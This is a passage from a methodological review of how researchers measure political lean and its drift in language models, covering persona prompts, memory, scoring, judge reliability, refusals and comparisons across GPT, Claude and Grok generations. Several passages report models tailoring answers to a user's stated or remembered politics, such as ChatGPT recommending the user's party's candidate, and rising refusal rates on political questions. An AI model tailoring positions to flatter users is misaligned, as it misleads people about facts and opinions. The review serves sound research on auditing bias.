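| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved all six models to the right of center, except on the Political Compass Test, where GPT-4o stayed on the left. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the typical spread between repeated runs was about a fifth of the conservative shift, even under the introduction that produced the noisiest answers.

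Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the progressive introduction changes little because the models already answer as if the questioner leans left. When asked to guess who the questioner was, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted on the 30 most partisan questions, they chose the Democratic option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent after the progressive introduction and 19 percent after the conservative one. Introducing the questioner as a university researcher auditing AI hardly changed the answers, as expected if the models already answer as if a researcher is asking.

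Another possibility is that the models read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers argue against this because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence, because with six models a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant.

In a further test, answers moved by at most 0.035 on the distance measure when the questioner was a student, a retiree or "an ordinary American", compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. This is evidence against the idea that the models lean left mainly to suit an academic audience, since a retiree should then have changed the answers more.

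The finding also affects how to read the other studies. Hanna and Hanna began their prompt by saying that the study was about political bias in AI, so the stability they found applies to a model that has been told it is being tested.

### Facts for different people

The Pew questions mostly ask for opinions. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also give different people different facts. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and crime, and repeated each request for 100 invented Americans with different ages, jobs and backgrounds. Software then scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 for identical. The average score was 0.86, and the models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Replies about the US trade deficit were the most alike (0.92) and those about housing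 costs the least (0.82).

These scores mean little without knowing how much a model's replies vary when the user stays the same, so the researchers also had each model answer one question 100 times for the same invented person. For 20 of the 25 models, replies to different people were less alike than replies to the same person. But when the researchers compared only the names of organizations, places and other entities in the replies, this was true of just 14 of the 25, about what chance would produce. The user seems to affect what a reply emphasizes more than which entities it mentions.

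The control used only one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, on which replies were somewhat more alike than average, so part of the gap may come from the topic. Some of the variation was harmless. For example, when asked about border security, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler explanations, comparing border documents to a library card.

Users rarely tell a chatbot who they are, but one with memory may be able to infer it. The Algorithms+Elections Project's comparison of ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off also found that memory moved them towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. For one Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer about the Senate race with memory off and recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The judge models found outright recommendations in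 only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Most of the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasized, as the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone.

Memory had a far smaller effect than a stated identity did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. This may be because ChatGPT had to infer users' politics from earlier conversations, if they had mentioned politics at all, and because it could write a full answer, whereas the models in that experiment had to choose one option. Differences between the models may also have contributed. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may still see the user's name and approximate location, so the true effect of knowing the user may be larger than 0.10.

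### What a difference has to exceed

A difference between versions or vendors should count only if it is larger than the variation within each model when the same questions are repeated or asked with a different option order, wording, answer format or assumed user. The questions must be the same because this variation differs so much between them. In Alali and colleagues' study, eight of the nine models answered inconsistently across the three direct wordings of the question about Kashmir, while no model changed its stance under any strategy on whether Palestinians are oppressed.

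Some studies already use part of this rule. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the shifts between languages with the variance across four repeated runs. This is better than having no baseline, but four runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, and repeating one prompt does not capture the variation caused by rewording it.

Suppose a researcher asks an old and a new version of a model the same question in four wordings, 20 times each, and scores the answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The table gives the hypothetical averages.

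| Wording | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

A researcher who used only the first wording would report a clear move to the right, and the result would be statistically significant if the answers varied little between runs. Across all four wordings, the average change is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.09, so there is no evidence of a general shift.

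More runs would not have helped. If a researcher uses W wordings and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(wording)/W + σ²(run)/(W × R)

where the two σ² terms are the variance between wordings and the variance between runs of one wording. Raising R shrinks only the second term. Once the averages for each wording are fairly steady, it is better to spend the remaining budget on new wordings.

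Averaging over option orders makes sense because nobody cares what a model says when "agree" comes first, but averaging over users can hide a change that matters. If a new version moved towards Democrats when talking to Democrats and towards Republicans when talking to Republicans, the average over both groups might not change. Researchers should therefore test each version with the same set of users and report the results for each group separately.

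## Scoring answers and measuring agreement

The scoring method affects whether a study finds a change in a model's answers. Suppose a model's old version answers that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, and its new version answers that most studies find it does, though the effect varies by city. The two answers would get the same score on a yes-or-no scale. They might be a point apart on a seven-point scale, and a measure of text similarity would mostly reflect the difference in length and wording.

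### Turning a reply into a number

The simplest method is forced choice, in which the model must pick from fixed options. Nobody has to interpret the reply, so any two researchers will record the same score. However, the score may not match what the model tells people who ask in their own words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put politically loaded questions to seven open-weight models in both formats. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6 percent of cases.

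A middle option is also hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research finding that people choose the middle category when they hold a moderate view, when they are undecided, and sometimes when they would rather not reveal their view. A model's "neutral" answer is at least as ambiguous. Separate options for "the evidence does not settle it" and "I prefer not to answer" would remove some of the ambiguity.

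Human coders can read free-text replies and take context into account, but they are slow and often disagree. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 replies from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They gave the same rating to 56 percent of the replies and came within one point on 95 percent. With this much disagreement, a one-point difference between two single answers is weak evidence that the answers differ.

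A judge model can apply a written scoring guide to thousands of replies. In the same study, GPT-4.1 matched one student exactly on 80 percent of replies and the other on 62 percent, so it agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average score of three judge models and human ratings on a scale from −3 to +3, though the researchers deliberately tested the kind of replies on which the judges agreed least. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between their judges' median score and human ratings, but they checked only replies from open-weight models. Pairs of judges chose the same category 70 to 78 percent of the time on those replies, compared with 40 to 58 percent on replies from closed models.

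Judge models can also score answers wrongly when they lack context from the conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users press six AI systems for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil. Most replied with a few words, usually just "Yes". The two judge models had instructions to score only the position stated in the answer. On a scale where 10 is full condemnation, in many cases one gave "Yes" a 5 and the other a 0. As a result, Gemma and Grok seemed to soften their condemnation under pressure. This apparent softening disappeared once Timoneda scored the one-word answers in context.

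The fourth method doesn't use categories at all. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the meaning of a text. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Cen and colleagues measured the distance from each day's answer to the average of the same model's answers to that question over the whole study. This let them search more than 12,000 differently worded prompts for sudden changes without writing a scoring guide for each.

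However, embeddings register a change of style as readily as a change of claim. One of the sudden changes Cen and colleagues found came on September 3, 2024. In an example they examined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender both before and after that date. The main difference was that the later reply began with an apology and called any prediction speculative.

Embeddings can also miss a reversal of the claim. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared 8,327 texts with two alternatives each, a rewrite that kept the facts and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". The average similarity (1 minus the distance) was 0.83 for the faithful rewrites and 0.99 for the altered copies. The embedding model was small and the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, so the gap may be narrower in other settings. *Text Corpora as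 Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of semantic similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. This is a serious weakness for political-factual questions, where opposing answers may differ only by the word "not". Embedding distance is useful for finding answers for a person to read, but it cannot establish that a model changed its position.

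### Refusals and hedged answers

Researchers can drop refusals, score them at the midpoint of the scale or count them separately, and the choice can reverse a result. In an invented example, a researcher asks two versions of a model the same question ten times each, scoring "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The old version gives nine yeses and one no. The new version gives three yeses, one hedged yes and six refusals.

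| Coding rule | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals, count a hedged yes as +1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Drop refusals, count a hedged yes as +0.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Score refusals as 0, count a hedged yes as +1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Score refusals as 0, count a hedged yes as +0.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The new version looks firmer than the old one under the first two rules and at most half as firm under the others. It is more informative to report how often each version answered (ten times out of ten for the old one, four for the new one) and the average position among those answers.

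Scoring refusals at the midpoint also makes very different models look alike. Timoneda notes that three systems could all average 5 on a 0–10 abortion scale: one that refuses everybody, one that gives everybody a balanced answer, and one that gives liberals and conservatives the answers each group wants. In Timoneda's experiment, DeepSeek took no position in 76 percent of its answers on abortion. When it took a position, its score moved 1.53 points with each step along a five-step range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users. If refusals were equally common for all users, scoring them as 5 would reduce that figure to about 0.37.

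Scoring refusals at the midpoint can also create an apparent lean. Suppose a model affirms human-caused climate change at 10 out of 10 whenever it answers, but refuses to answer half of the users who doubt it. If refusals are scored as 5, the average for those users is 7.5, even though every answer they received scored 10.

Dropping refusals from the scoring hides unequal treatment when a model refuses more prompts about one group than another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In the first of two data sets, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Including the refusals did not expose this gap, because most of the scoring tools treated a polite refusal as unbiased. Without refusals,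 one judge model flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, which made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer even though Llama 3.1 had refused more prompts about them. A judge model that scores one reply at a time can't detect a difference in refusal rates between groups.

Text searches can miss refusals. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, which missed 20 refusals in the second data set that had a curly one. All 20 were replies to North Korean prompts. Without a correction, the ratio of North Korean to American refusals would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

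Excluding models that refuse too often can remove some that would answer under a different prompt. Barmettler's cutoff on Smartvote was a refusal rate of 25 percent, but a model's rate depends heavily on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the Swiss referendum questions with a short German text but only 13 percent with the full text.

Judges need a rule for scoring hedged answers. Timoneda told them to score a hedged but clear answer by the position it takes, and to move it towards the middle only if the hedging seriously weakens that position. Ordinary caveats about rare side effects, for example, did not change the score of an answer that vaccines are safe. It is still hard to tell a hedged position from no position. In a pilot study on abortion, the judges excluded 555 of 700 answers, nearly all because they took no position. Timoneda had scored the same answers by hand and given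 203 of the 555 a 6, slightly on the side of legal abortion.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a judge that scores refusal, on five levels, separately from hedging. The researchers then check whether a model refuses or hedges more when users ask it to argue one side than the other. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category, besides refusals and answers, for replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In their first data set, 28 of 160 scored replies about Americans took this form, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans, so hedges and refusals fell on different groups.

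### Formulas for agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two models give the same label:

p_o = (number of items with the same label) / N

It can be high simply because both models give one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur if each model kept its overall rate of each label but assigned the labels to items at random:

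κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the product of the two models' rates for each label, summed over all labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two models each say yes to 90 of 100 items:

| | Model B: yes | Model B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: yes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Model A: no | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

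Suppose two models each say yes to 90 of 100 yes-or-no items, with both saying yes to 82 and both saying no to 2. Raw agreement is (82 + 2) / 100 = 0.84. Agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each model had said yes to 50 items and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68.

Kappa is low even though the models usually agree. The list provides little evidence about whether they answer no to the same items, and that evidence suggests they mostly don't. Each model answered no ten times, but only two of those items were the same. Kappa is also unstable here, since one more shared no, with the same totals, would have doubled it to 0.22. Similarly, Timoneda's judges agreed on 98 percent of their labels for answers about Nazism, but kappa was only 0.25 because nearly every answer took a position. A list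 with equal numbers of true and false statements avoids most of the problem, and studies with unbalanced lists should report both percent agreement and kappa.

For scores on an ordered scale, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, usually by the square of the distance. Two simpler measures for scores x and y are

mean absolute difference = Σ|x_i − y_i| / N

rate of opposite signs = (number of items where x_i × y_i < 0) / N

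The second measure applies when zero is the political center. It counts only pairs of answers on opposite sides of it, so it is sensitive to scoring errors near zero. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test of contested terms, the share of free-text pairs in which a model changed sides ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which judge scored them, but the average size of the shift barely depended on the judge.

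The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. It has two common forms:

ICC(C,1) = σ²(item) / (σ²(item) + σ²(residual))

ICC(A,1) = σ²(item) / (σ²(item) + σ²(scorer) + σ²(residual))

A measure of consistency ignores any constant gap between scorers, while a measure of absolute agreement counts that gap as disagreement. The scorers can be two judges or two versions of a model.

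Suppose an old version scores −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 on five questions, and a new version scores −1, 0, +1, +2 and +3. The new version is one point further right on every question, so the mean absolute difference is 1. No answers have opposite signs, and ICC(C,1), the consistency form, is 1. ICC(A,1) is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5), or 0.83. A study that reported only ICC(C,1) or the rate of opposite signs would miss the shift.

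### How reliable judge models are

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested judges more thoroughly than most studies do. The study gave seven open-weight models pairs of invented conflict scenarios that differed only in which country was the aggressor. For example, in one version Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill Ukrainian civilians, and in the other the countries swap places. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two replies and rated how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, such as loaded language and the assignment of blame. The total runs from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored the same 5,600 pairs.

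| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, replies shown in the opposite order | Weighted kappa | 0.82 (Claude), 0.83 (GLM) |
| Same judge, replies shown in the opposite order | Identical total score | 44% (Claude), 43% (GLM) |
| Claude and GLM | Weighted kappa | 0.64 |
| Claude and GLM | ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1) | 0.89 and 0.74 |
| Judge and human annotators | Weighted kappa | 0.50 (Claude), 0.33 (GLM) |
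| Two human annotators | Weighted kappa | 0.75 |

Showing the replies in the opposite order changed Claude's total by 0.83 points on average, so Abboud and colleagues used the mean of both orders. The comparison with humans was a harder test than a random sample would have been, because half of the 50 pairs were those on which the two AI judges disagreed most. On the other 25 pairs, which were chosen at random, weighted kappa was 0.69 for Claude, 0.66 for GLM and 0.81 between the two humans. These figures are rough because the sample is so small.

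On average, GLM scored each of the seven models 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude did, so absolute agreement was lower than consistency. The two judges still ranked the models in nearly the same order and reached the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Researchers can so compare models scored by the same judge, but they should not score an old version with one judge and a new version with another.

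The researchers also measured a noise floor by changing only the first line of the prompt, from "Consider the following scenario:" to "Please consider the following scenario:", and having Claude compare the new replies with the originals. The countries kept their roles, so an ideal score would have been close to zero. For countries in conflict or political tension, the average was 2.54, compared with 3.78 when the countries swapped roles. About two-thirds of the apparent inequality was therefore unrelated to the countries. Swapping roles added 1.24 points for these countries and 0.57 for fictional countries and countries without a recent conflict.

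Part of this floor comes from the models, whose replies can change with any small change to the prompt, and part comes from the judge. Under the scoring guide, Claude was supposed to ignore differences in length and wording that did not affect how a reply treated either country, but only 7 percent of the reworded pairs scored zero. The floor also varied by dimension. Rewording produced 0.94 of the 1.10 points for unequal arguments but only 0.30 of the 0.62 for loaded language, so the score for loaded language depends more on the countries.

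Refusals affected the scores here too. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest score for unequal treatment, 4.96, which fell to 3.56 without the pairs in which it refused at least once. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, and often refused both versions of a scenario, which counts as equal treatment. Abboud and colleagues attribute its low score partly to these refusals, but leaving them out raised it only to 2.98.

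### When scoring methods disagree

*Whose Side Are You On?* uses 4,600 posts on X by governing and opposition politicians in 23 countries to compare scoring methods. It compares each model's answers to five multiple-choice questions with the model's written reply and comment. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, sorted the replies and comments into support, oppose, neutral or uncertain.

The researchers examined 2,000 cases from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed in 73 percent of them. Within that group, the multiple-choice result matched the reply in 59.8 percent of cases, and all three methods agreed in 48.9 percent.

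Two annotators then examined 30 disagreements, which gave 90 assessments, one for each method in each case. They found 22 weak or qualified stances and only three errors by the judge. A model might choose "support" from a list but write a reply so cautious that the judge labeled it neutral. Other disagreements arose because the model missed the main point of the post (ten cases), found too little information in it (nine) or refused (five). The paper does not make clear whether the 22 weak stances are out of 30 or 90, so they could account for nearly three-quarters of the sample or about one-quarter. The low number of judge errors is surprising, because in a separate check the judge mislabeled 11 of 70 free-text answers.

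Larger models were mostly no more consistent than smaller ones. The table shows agreement across the multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge, by model size in billions of parameters.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
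| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

Only DeepSeek improved at every step. All of these models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

Measured consistency depends partly on how researchers treat neutral answers. Training Gemma 3 12B to follow instructions raised its share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 percent and lowered its agreement from 60.8 to 49.5 percent. When the researchers left out "neutral" and "not sure" answers, agreement hardly changed (67.8 percent before training and 68.2 percent after). The trained model switched more often between taking a side and staying neutral, but was no more likely to switch between support and opposition.

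## How answers change between model generations

When a vendor replaces a model, the new one may take different positions on political questions, refuse to answer them more or less often, or hedge more or less. A single score combines these changes, and several well-known findings about models "moving right" look different when the changes are considered separately.

### Setting up the comparison

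A researcher who wants to know whether a new model answers differently from its predecessor can proceed in five steps.

1. Choose a dated snapshot of each model, not an alias, and record its identifier.
2. Send both models identical prompts, with the same language, system prompt, option order and search settings. If only the new model can work through intermediate steps before answering, test it with that mode on and off where the vendor allows it.
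3. Question both models in the same days. Otherwise news or a change in the service may look like a difference between models.
4. Repeat every question for both models, in several wordings, so that each has its own noise floor.
5. Score all the answers with the same judge. For each model, report how often it refused, how often it hedged and which side it took when it took one.

It also helps to work out in advance how small a change the study could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies of changing models and points out that none of them states this. A rough figure is easy to calculate. Average the repeats for each question, subtract the old model's average from the new one's, and call the standard deviation of these differences s. With Q questions, the standard error of the overall change is

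s / √Q

A shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the shifts on individual questions, measured on a scale from −1 to +1, that is about 0.10. A study of this size that finds no change could easily have missed a shift smaller than that.

### When the new model answers fewer questions

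Suppose an old model answers 100 questions, leaning left on 60 and right on 40. The new model answers 50 of them, leaning left on 30 and right on 20, and refuses the rest.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 50 |
| Left share of answers | 60% | 60% |
| Surplus of left answers over right answers | 20 | 10 |
| Average score, with left as −1, right as +1 and refusals as 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

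Users who get an answer are as likely as before to get a left-leaning one, but the model now gives half as many left-leaning answers. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the lean has not changed, and another that it has halved.

Even the unchanged 60 percent may be misleading, because the old model's figure covers 100 questions and the new model's covers only 50. The researcher should check how the old model answered the 50 questions that the new one still answers. If it answered 40 of them to the left and 10 to the right, the left share on those questions fell from 80 to 60 percent, a clear move to the right. The overall share stays at 60 percent in that case because most of the questions the new model refuses (30 of the 50) are ones the old model answered to the right. If the old model had instead split the 50 still-answered questions evenly, the new one would have moved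 left, and the totals in the table would be the same.

Nobody knows how the new model would have answered the 50 questions it refused. Its left share would be 80 percent if all those answers had leaned left and 30 percent if they had all leaned right. Timoneda reports worst-case limits of this kind alongside the main estimates. The limits are wide when refusals are common, which correctly reflects the uncertainty about the missing answers.

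### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison, tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6 to 22.1 percent. For example, the March snapshot answered that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June snapshot answered that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions.

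GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question in June, but 27 percent of its opinions had changed since March. When the researchers ran each snapshot twice, answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0 percent for the June one. The change between snapshots was therefore about 20 points above the higher of these rates, which measure only the variation from repeating the same wording at a low temperature.

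Their results on nonpolitical factual questions show that a stable accuracy score can conceal many changed answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between the snapshots, yet 27.9 percent of its answers changed. The later snapshot corrected some errors and made about as many new ones. The researchers don't report how much the answers varied when the same snapshot took the exam again, so some of the change may be noise. Two model generations could likewise get the same score on a set of factual questions about politics but give different answers to a quarter of them.

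A change in a model's default answer can also look like a change in its knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent on a list in which half the numbers were prime, because the June snapshot labeled nearly every number composite. On a list of only composite numbers, that snapshot would have had near-perfect accuracy.

In another study of these early models, *“Turning right”?* (2025), Liu, Panwang and Gu gave versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test to look for a shift in political position. They collected 3,000 responses from each model, used three accounts in case ChatGPT treated users differently, and left the randomness at its default setting, according to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025). All versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the test, but the newer ones were significantly further right.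 With so many responses, even a small shift would be statistically significant, so the size of the shift matters more than the significance test.

### Later OpenAI models, in English and Spanish

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The study followed several of the steps above, using dated identifiers, more than one prompt for each questionnaire and statistical tests of the changes between models. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models leaned less to the left than the older ones but still produced progressive personality profiles.

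*Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested three of the same generations and got a different result. Each model took the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test. Lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic axis, English | −2.77 | −1.86 | −3.65 |
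| Economic axis, Spanish | −1.72 | −2.15 | −3.34 |
| Social axis, English | −4.15 | −4.57 | −5.20 |
| Social axis, Spanish | −4.24 | −4.90 | −5.77 |

On the social axis, each generation is more libertarian than the last in both English and Spanish. On the economic axis, the score moved 0.90 points to the right in English between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but 0.43 points to the left in Spanish. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also ran the test in French. Adding the French differences to the English scores gives about −0.5 for GPT-3.5 and −2.5 for GPT-4o, a move of about two points to the left. An audit in English alone would have found a rightward drift that does not appear in Spanish or French.

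The researchers acknowledge that the translations may not be exactly equivalent. However, switching to Spanish moved GPT-3.5 to the right and GPT-4o to the left, whereas a translation that simply made statements sound more right-wing should have moved every model the same way.

GPT-5.2 was the furthest left of the three on the economic axis in both languages, which is hard to reconcile with Aksoy and colleagues' finding that newer models lean less to the left. This may be because Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged each score over six system prompts, run three times each. One prompt was neutral, and the other five told the model to adopt an Argentine political identity, from Kirchnerism on the left to the libertarianism of President Javier Milei. The averages therefore depend partly on how thoroughly each model plays a role. Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) found that larger models follow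 ideological cues more strongly, and that models respond more to right-authoritarian cues than to left-libertarian ones. Both effects would tend to move a larger model's average to the right, so role-playing may not explain why GPT-5.2 scored furthest left. Scores from the neutral prompt alone would allow a better comparison between the two studies.

The evidence on OpenAI's recent model generations includes a move to the right, a move to the left and, when Alali and colleagues asked direct questions, no change of side between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each of these results may be correct, but together they do not show a general direction.

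### Weekly questions to three vendors

*Changing Tunes* (2026), by Nogueira and colleagues, follows models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. The researchers based 200 questions on real changes in regulation, covering 12 political topics, and asked the models all of them every week. The answers were mostly neutral, with a small drift to the right that grew over time. The drift was larger for some topics and models than for others and often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more and expressed less certainty over time.

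When answers shift abruptly on the day a vendor replaces a model, the new model is the likely cause. Political news during those 36 weeks could also have changed the answers, but it would not usually break on the same day. The timing does not show what about the model caused the shift, since a new release may include more recent training data as well as other changes.

Hedging may account for some of the drift. Suppose a model's unhedged answers average −0.4 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and hedged answers score zero. If the share of hedged answers rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall average moves right, from −0.32 to −0.24, even though the unhedged answers are as far left as before. More hedging would therefore make a group of models that started left of center appear to drift right. Distinguishing this from a change in the models' positions requires the average score of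 the unhedged answers alone.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a less sensitive test from 2025, in which seven chatbots took the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. Researchers asked each question three times and kept the most frequent answer. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of center and had not changed meaningfully in response to the new administration in Washington.

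The Brookings researchers used the same prompts as David Rozado's 2024 analysis and compared their results with his, but they did not question the old models again. Any difference in procedure between the two studies could have created an apparent change or hidden a real one. Keeping only the most frequent of three answers also hides small shifts. If a model's rate of agreement with a statement fell from 90 to 70 percent, the majority answer would usually still be "agree". Brookings' finding of little change and the small drift reported in *Changing Tunes* can therefore both be right.

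Brookings found a bigger change in willingness to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option and added context about the debate. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, even though the researchers told reluctant chatbots up to five times to pick an option. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary. Scoring such a choice as a political position would be a mistake, and repeated prompting makes that mistake more likely.

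### Grok

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the best-documented political shift. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the version released the next day named low fertility rates instead. Brookings also cites a *New York Times* analysis that compared how Grok's May and July versions answered the same political questions. More than half of the answers moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy.

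Even Grok's shift depends on the test. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. A vendor can change a model's answers to some questions while leaving others much the same.

Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 shows that answers can change for some users and not others. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion, asked Grok for its position and then pressed it twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 250 of these conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and 250 with Grok 4.3 in July, and had GPT-5.5 score both sets from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Each share in the table is out of 150 answers.

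| User | Grok 3: share taking a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: share taking a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

If refusals count as 5, the average falls only slightly, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Without the refusals, it falls from 5.7 to 3.6. Some of that fall comes from a change in which users got an answer. Most of the positions Grok 3 took were in replies to liberals, while about half of Grok 4.3's were in replies to conservatives. If Grok 4.3 had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been about 4.5. By this calculation, changed positions account for 1.3 points of the 2.2-point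 fall, and the different mix of users accounts for 0.9.

The new version's answers to strongly liberal users moved right and no longer repeated those users' own views back to them, but its answers to moderately conservative users moved closer to the middle. The figure for strongly conservative users of Grok 3 is based on only two answers. The two sets of conversations took place five months apart, so the comparison does not meet the third condition above. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had intended the change.

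### What could cause a shift

Scores can change a lot between generations even on subjects that have little to do with party politics. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open-weight lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, fairness and safety, using 200 questions from each of five standard tests. From one generation to the next, a line's score on a test changed by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 points expected from sampling error alone. The 2.2-point figure is approximate because it treats results from the same model as independent. Of the changes, 47.5 percent were declines. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen scored 42.5, then 51.3, then 24.7 percent, while Mistral stayed between 50 and 51. The models were all small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had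 modified four of the five tests.

**Model size.** New generations are often larger than old ones, and larger models may lean further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) scored open-weight models on their answers to the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application. The score is how far left of center a model would sit in the German parliament, with 100 percent as the far left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9 percent, those with 32 billion averaged 14 percent, and the largest averaged 22 percent. Llama 3 models were about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. Translating the statements had a larger effect, moving a model's score by 3.5 points on average.

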